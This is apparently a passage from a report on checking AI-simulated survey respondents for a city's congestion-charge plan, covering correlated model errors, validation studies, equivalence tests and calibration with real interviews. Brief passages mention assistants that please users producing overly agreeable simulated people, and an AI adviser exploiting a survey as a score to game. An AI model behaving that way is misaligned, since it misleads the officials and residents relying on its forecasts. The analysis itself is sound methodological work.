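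Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't establish the independence of separately written programs when failures have to be extremely rare, as they do in aircraft. The office's models are wrong often enough for it to count the mistakes, but it will have few cases. Suppose it finds 40, and each model is right on 80 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, it should expect both models to be wrong on one or two cases, compared with five or six if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The office could detect that difference, but a correlation of 0.3 would be hard to tell from zero, because chance alone moves the measured value by about 0.16 in either direction.

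The office should also change one thing at a time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes such a design for software, with twelve models, 224 problems, five programming languages and three ways of prompting. A city could vary the prompt, the supplier and the type of simulator separately to learn which change lowers the correlation before paying for all of them.

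If it has no cases with known outcomes, it can compare how the candidates write, using the file-compression method that Tieman and Markou used. The link between similar writing and shared failures was weak on average but stronger on the hardest tests, with a rank correlation of −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam. The link is strong enough to help choose between two otherwise equal simulators, but not to estimate r. When models work as agents, Tieman and Markou also suggest comparing the complete systems, including their instructions, memory and tools, because different models can become more alike if they share instructions and search the same documents.

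Suppliers could help by disclosing each model's lineage, including the date its training text ends. For simulators without a language model, the office should likewise ask which surveys they use, where their assumptions about behaviour come from, and whether a language model wrote any of their code.

If the training data are secret, the office can't find out whether two models share an error because they learned from the same text, so it can't tell which other questions the error will affect. It also can't be certain that its 40 test cases were new to both models, or that neither model learned from the other's answers. The developers of OLMo-2 publish its training text, but nobody can work out how much it overlaps with the adviser's unless the adviser's developer publishes that too. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the correlation the office measured in spring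 may not hold in autumn.

Even complete disclosure wouldn't let the office calculate r. Knight and Leveson had all 27 programs, the students' work logs and background questionnaires from all but one student, but they could only suggest explanations for the shared faults. For example, some parts of the problem may have been harder, or testing may have already caught the mistakes that only one person made. They found out how often the programs failed together by running them.

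## How much human data does a simulated result need behind it?

The office's 40 known cases would show how often its two models fail together. Social scientists have many more known results in their archives of past experiments, and a test on one of these archives gives the best reason so far to trust simulated publics.

### Predicting 70 experiments

For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different texts and answer the same questions, and the difference between the groups' average answers measures the effect of the text. The researchers gave GPT-4 the texts, the questions and descriptions of invented participants, including their age, education, party and ideology. They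 then calculated each effect from GPT-4's answers in the same way.

In an earlier version of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real results was 0.85 across 476 effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The version published in *Nature* in July 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain those correlations.

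This is encouraging for the transport office, because GPT-4 predicted how much a change in the text would shift people's responses, and the office wants to know how much a discount would shift support. But the predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. If support rises by seven points among the simulated residents, the office should expect a rise of three or four among real ones. A correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

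GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, than with those of the 70 survey experiments. Its correlations for the megastudies were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, describes the megastudies as field experiments and the predictions as much less accurate. An office that has to choose among versions of one plan, and cares what drivers do, has a question closer to those in the megastudies than to those in the survey experiments.

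Cui and colleagues repeated more than 150 psychology and management experiments with language models. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, which are effects that differ between groups or conditions. For example, a discount might win over low earners more than high earners. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved predictions for unseen studies by fine-tuning models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments.

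In *Position*, a 2025 paper, Anthis, Liu and colleagues take Hewitt and colleagues' results as support for using simulations now, but only in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. For more ambitious uses, they recommend that researchers keep testing and revising their simulators as models improve. They also warn that assistants trained to please their users may produce unrealistically agreeable simulated people. In Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, Anthis says another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers also work on the problem.

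The simulated residents could be used for exploration, such as listing objections to the congestion charge, but telling the council that 61 per cent of residents support the charge is a claim about what real residents think.

### A simulator that always predicts no effect

Researchers often use an equivalence test, similar to Zerhoudi's rule for valid results, to check whether a simulated effect matches a real one. The simulation passes if the whole 90 per cent interval around its error lies within a margin fixed in advance, such as five percentage points.

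Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a simulator can pass without responding to anything. If it always predicts an effect of zero, its error is just the size of the real effect. It therefore passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin,

where b is the effect measured in people and SE is its standard error.

Suppose the city once tested a leaflet about bus fares on 2,000 residents, half of whom read it. Support for a fare rise was one point higher among the readers, with a standard error of 2.24 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors (3.7 points) to the one-point difference gives 4.7, so a prediction of no effect would pass at a margin of five points. The office would therefore learn almost nothing about whether simulated residents react as people do if its simulator also passed on this leaflet.

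Now suppose the leaflet had raised support by eight points. A simulator that predicts seven points is off by one, so it passes with a sum of 4.7 if it uses enough simulated residents to make its own sampling noise negligible. This pass is informative because a prediction of zero would fail, with a sum of 11.7.

Shao and colleagues applied this check to the 156 effects that the original researchers in Hewitt and colleagues' archive had set out to test, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. They compared GPT-4 with two simulators that ignore the treatment. One always predicts exactly zero, and the other has GPT-4's random noise but no real response:

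| | GPT-4 | Always zero | No response, with GPT-4's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on which it passes | 58 | 72 | 61.4 expected |
| Passes where "always zero" fails | 16 | 0 | 1.58 expected |

The simulator that always predicts zero passes more often than GPT-4. The second row gives fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments, since 16 is about ten times the number expected by chance.

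GPT-4's main fault was the size of its predictions. Its squared error was only 10 per cent lower than if it had always predicted zero. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the predictions by a factor learned from the other studies in the archive, the reduction rose to 66 per cent. So a simple correction can make a simulator that ranks effects well much more accurate, but learning that correction requires human results.

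Shao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, on two experiments about climate change. In one, some of the 4,003 American participants learned that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak up about the climate (by 0.007 standard deviations). Sonnet predicted 0.028 and passed, but a Qwen and a Gemma model that predicted small effects in the wrong direction also passed, and so would a model that always predicted zero.

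The message did change what people believed about other Americans, by 0.351 standard deviations, but Sonnet's simulated people changed by only 0.065. The simulated people who had underestimated support the most did revise their beliefs the most, which was the right pattern. Shao and colleagues singled out the belief result after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it is a reason not to halve every simulated effect routinely, because here the simulated people reacted too little.

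The same problem affects predictions about individuals. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a test of how well 27 models could predict the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to social media posts. The Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reports in *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* that the models were right 70.7 per cent of the time on average, while always guessing the most common reactions would have scored about 79.3 per cent. In a second test that corrected for such guessing, the best models scored about 65.5 per cent, where 50 means no skill. For any accuracy figure, the office should ask what a simulator that ignored the plan would have scored.

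### Does a good record cover the next plan?

Even demanding tests can only check a simulator on questions people have already answered. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the usual practice "validate-then-simulate". Researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it alone in a related setting where nobody has collected human data.

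Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions that together would justify this. One is that the model's training data contain none of the situations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If the training data included the old cases but not the new ones, the model's score on the old cases would overstate how well it does on the new ones. The office can rarely check this condition when the training data are secret.

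The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the researcher's estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 100 of 1,000 residents are van drivers, a simulator can be right about 90 per cent of residents and wrong about every van driver. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90 per cent accuracy. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30 per cent, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

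To check this condition for the congestion charge, the office would need real residents' answers about the charge, and those answers would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

It is hard to guess which questions a simulator will get right. Pew Research Center built simulated versions of its survey respondents with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one model came within five points of the real answers on average. These questions include approval of President Trump, concern about housing costs, and whether police should be free to stop and search people. The two models succeeded on different questions, so an office that had checked one model would have to repeat the check after switching to the other.

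A good record of past predictions is useful evidence. Engineers and weather forecasters also rely on past success, and GPT-4's results on unpublished studies should raise confidence in its predictions for similar American survey experiments. The record is much weaker evidence for predictions about a daily fee that people pay for years, because most of the archived studies measure what people say a few minutes after reading something.

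The office can get a firmer guarantee by defining the new cases in advance. Manning and Horton did this for economic games by listing every variation of a game and testing a random selection on people. The office could list its 100 designs, draw 20 at random, and survey residents about each. The average error on those 20 is a fair estimate of the average error on all 100, even if the simulator is biased. But the office wants to adopt the design with the highest simulated score, and that score is likely to be more overstated than most.

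### Correcting the simulation with 300 interviews

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways to deal with a simulator's errors. The first, which they call heuristic, is to adjust the prompt, the temperature or the training until simulated answers look more like real ones, and then use the simulated answers alone. This can greatly improve a simulator, but it doesn't show how wrong the next result will be. The second is statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to measure the simulator's errors and correct the result.

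One calibration method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For the congestion charge, with invented figures, it works like this:

- The simulator answers for 10,000 resident profiles, and 61 per cent support the plan.
- The office surveys 300 real residents drawn at random, and 48 per cent support it.
- The simulator also answers for those 300 people, from their profiles alone, and 60 per cent support it.

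For the same 300 people, the simulator is 12 points too high. Subtracting that average gap from the large simulation gives 61 − 12 = 49 per cent. The general formula starts from the real survey and adjusts it:

estimate = 48 − λ × (60 − 61).

The simulator predicts slightly less support among the 300 people than in the city as a whole, which suggests that the sample includes a few too many opponents. The correction therefore raises the survey result a little, by an amount that depends on λ, the weight given to the simulator. At λ = 1, the estimate is 49 per cent, and at λ = 0, it is the uncorrected survey result of 48 per cent.

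The survey alone has a 95 per cent interval of about 5.7 points either way. How much the simulation narrows it depends on ρ, the correlation between the simulated and real answers of the same people. With n real people, N simulated ones and the best choice of λ, the variance falls to

(variance of the survey result) × [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)].

| Correlation ρ | 95% interval, in points either way | Number of real people that would give the same precision |
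|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 329 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 396 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 572 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1,405 |

If simulated answers don't correlate with real ones, 10,000 of them add nothing. Adding more simulated residents hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5 an unlimited number would be equivalent to 400 real people instead of 396. An office that always subtracts the full gap (λ = 1) can make its estimate less precise. If the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones but don't correlate with them, the interval widens from 5.7 to 8.1 points.

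Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far improved precision only slightly. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 people's decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and got the precision of at most 11,275 people. Another team that used 100 real answers from each of two large surveys gained at most 14 per cent. At that rate, the office's 10,000 simulated residents would be worth about 40 extra interviews. They may still be worth buying, since simulated answers cost little. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers split a budget between people and predictions.

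Calibration also removes the circularity, which a second simulator can't do. The corrected estimate stays valid even if the adviser and the simulator are the same model, because real residents' answers determine the correction. A shared error about van drivers makes the simulated answers less useful but doesn't bias the corrected estimate. The earlier work on prompts and interviews helps here by raising ρ, which narrows the interval.

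### What the correction assumes

The 300 real residents and the 10,000 profiles must come from the same population, or the office must be able to weight them to match. If van drivers don't answer surveys, the correction will be based only on the simulation's errors for everyone else. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension for unrepresentative samples, but it works only if the office correctly models either who answers or how they answer.

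The simulator also mustn't have learned from the survey answers that the office uses to correct it, and the sample has to be large enough to measure the gap for the group being studied. If 12 of the 300 are van drivers, a 95 per cent interval for their support extends about 28 points either way, so the council will learn little about them from any correction based on those 12.

Once the office has enough interviews to estimate the simulator's errors, it may have enough to answer the question directly, without the simulation. Hullman and colleagues raise the same point, and think the extra complexity is most likely to be worthwhile where precision matters a great deal and interviews are expensive. For a plain question about support, the office could just report the survey results.

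### Opinions today and behaviour next year

Calibration corrects the simulated answers to a question by comparing them with real answers to the same question. If the question is "Do you support this plan?", the result is an estimate of how many residents would say yes today. The council also needs to know things that no resident can tell it yet: how many drivers will stop coming, whether shops will lose trade, and how people will feel about the charge after paying it for a year.

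Suppose the simulator predicts that 20 per cent of drivers would stop driving into the centre. In a survey, 30 per cent of real drivers say they would stop, so the office corrects the forecast to 30. After the charge begins, 12 per cent stop. The correction replaced a simulated intention with a real one, as intended, but made the forecast of behaviour worse.

Such quantities can be only loosely connected. In Shao and colleagues' climate experiment, the message changed real people's beliefs about others considerably but hardly changed their intentions. A correction learned from beliefs would not have helped predict intentions, let alone what people did afterwards.

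The charge would also change the conditions under which people answered. A driver who says she'll pay may change her mind once she sees how many others have switched to the bus. The city's past records can't supply the missing correction either, because the city had no charge when they were made. Records from other cities help only if their residents and transport are similar enough, and Zerhoudi's correction across countries relied on the same assumption.

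### Surveys, pilots and staged rollout

How much human data the office needs therefore depends on what it wants to tell the council. These sample sizes assume simple random samples, opinion divided about evenly, and 95 per cent intervals:

| What the office wants to report | Human data it needs |
|---|---|
| Objections that residents might raise | None to draft the list, but facts to check each objection |
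| Support for the final plan, within 6 points | About 270 residents |
| Support for the final plan, within 3 points | About 1,070 residents |
| How much the discount adds to support, within 5 points | About 770 residents for each version |
| Van drivers' support, within 10 points | About 100 van drivers |
| How many drivers would stop coming | Records of real journeys under the charge |

On the gains measured so far, good simulated answers might reduce the survey samples by about 12 per cent.

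The survey has to come after the last rewrite and describe the plan the council will vote on. If the adviser changes the plan in response to the survey, the office needs to survey new people about the new version. Otherwise, the survey becomes another score the adviser can exploit.

A pilot can measure behaviour. The city might charge for entry to one district for six months and compare its traffic with that of a similar district without a charge. If traffic falls by 14 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second, the charge may account for the difference of nine percentage points. But roadworks in either district could produce a similar difference, and surveying more residents wouldn't remove that uncertainty, because the city has only two districts to compare.

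Shao and colleagues calculated how much this imprecision limits checks on a simulator, using an experiment in which an AI facilitator led discussion groups to share 2.9 more facts on average. With 70 groups in each condition, the standard error was 0.81 facts, so even a perfect simulation couldn't pass an equivalence test with a margin below 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts, almost half the effect. Few cities have the 140 districts needed to match that sample size, so a pilot can reveal that a simulator was badly wrong but will seldom show that it was nearly right.

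In the same experiment, simulated groups running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 already shared 27.24 of the 30 available facts without a facilitator, so they could improve by at most 2.76 facts, less than the improvement in real groups. Similarly, a clearer explanation can't help simulated residents who already understand the discount, so the pilot should also record how many eligible people apply.

Pilots are biased too, because people know the charge will end. A courier won't buy a smaller van or find new customers for a six-month trial. Staged rollout avoids part of this by making the charge permanent but introducing it one district at a time, or starting with a low fee. If the city orders the districts by lot, those still waiting are a fair comparison. Before each stage, the office can write down what the adviser and the simulator predict. After several stages, it will know how large their errors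 were for this policy in this city, which is better evidence than either model's record on anything else.

### Participation, accountability and reporting

In the paper on preconditions discussed at the start, Luo, Arora and Guirado ask for more than accurate predictions. They argue that nobody should simulate a population unless that population participates and someone is accountable for the result. They also call for reports on how simulations are developed and used.

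For the congestion charge, participation could mean that van drivers and carers help decide which groups the simulation includes, what the profiles say about them and which outcomes count. They may notice that the simulated couriers all start work at six, which no equivalence test on past leaflets would reveal. Accountability could mean that a named official signs the forecast and later has to explain any difference between it and the traffic counts. The signature shouldn't be a formality, because simulations can be misused. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that they could help pick out social media posts likely to discourage vaccination, and a council could use simulated residents to find the most persuasive leaflet for a bad plan.

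Shao and colleagues' protocol covers part of what a report should contain. Before running the simulation, the researcher states its purpose, the quantity to predict and the acceptable error, and checks whether a prediction of no effect would meet that standard. Afterwards, the researcher adds checks suited to the claim and publishes all results, including failures. Hullman and colleagues also want laboratories to report how they used simulations to choose what to study and what the later human studies found, which would show how far simulated rankings can be trusted. A city could do the same by publishing how many drafts it tested, which model versions it used and the results of the final survey.

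Clear labelling also matters for later simulations. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich, commented on the *Nature* study for the Science Media Center and was quoted in taz. He fears a degenerative process if such methods spread, in which synthetic data produce results that feed the next generation of synthetic data. If the city puts "61 per cent support" on its website without saying that the supporters were simulated, later advisers and simulators may both be trained on it as a fact about residents.

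These requirements take money and time. A survey might delay the charge by weeks and a pilot by a year, and people would breathe exhaust in the meantime. Small towns may not be able to afford either. If every simulation needs a public report, officials may keep using chatbots informally without disclosing it, which would be worse than using them openly with no report.

The cost of collecting human data is a good reason to check less when less is at stake, but not to rely on the simulation alone. The office doesn't need 300 interviews for each of its 100 drafts. It can use simulated residents to reject the worst drafts, survey real residents about the one it means to propose, and make the first stage of the charge easy to reverse. A trial fee that the city can cancel needs less evidence in advance than a new bus tunnel. If even one survey costs too much for a small town, its council can still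 vote on the plan, with a report that describes the 61 per cent as a model's prediction that nobody has checked with residents.
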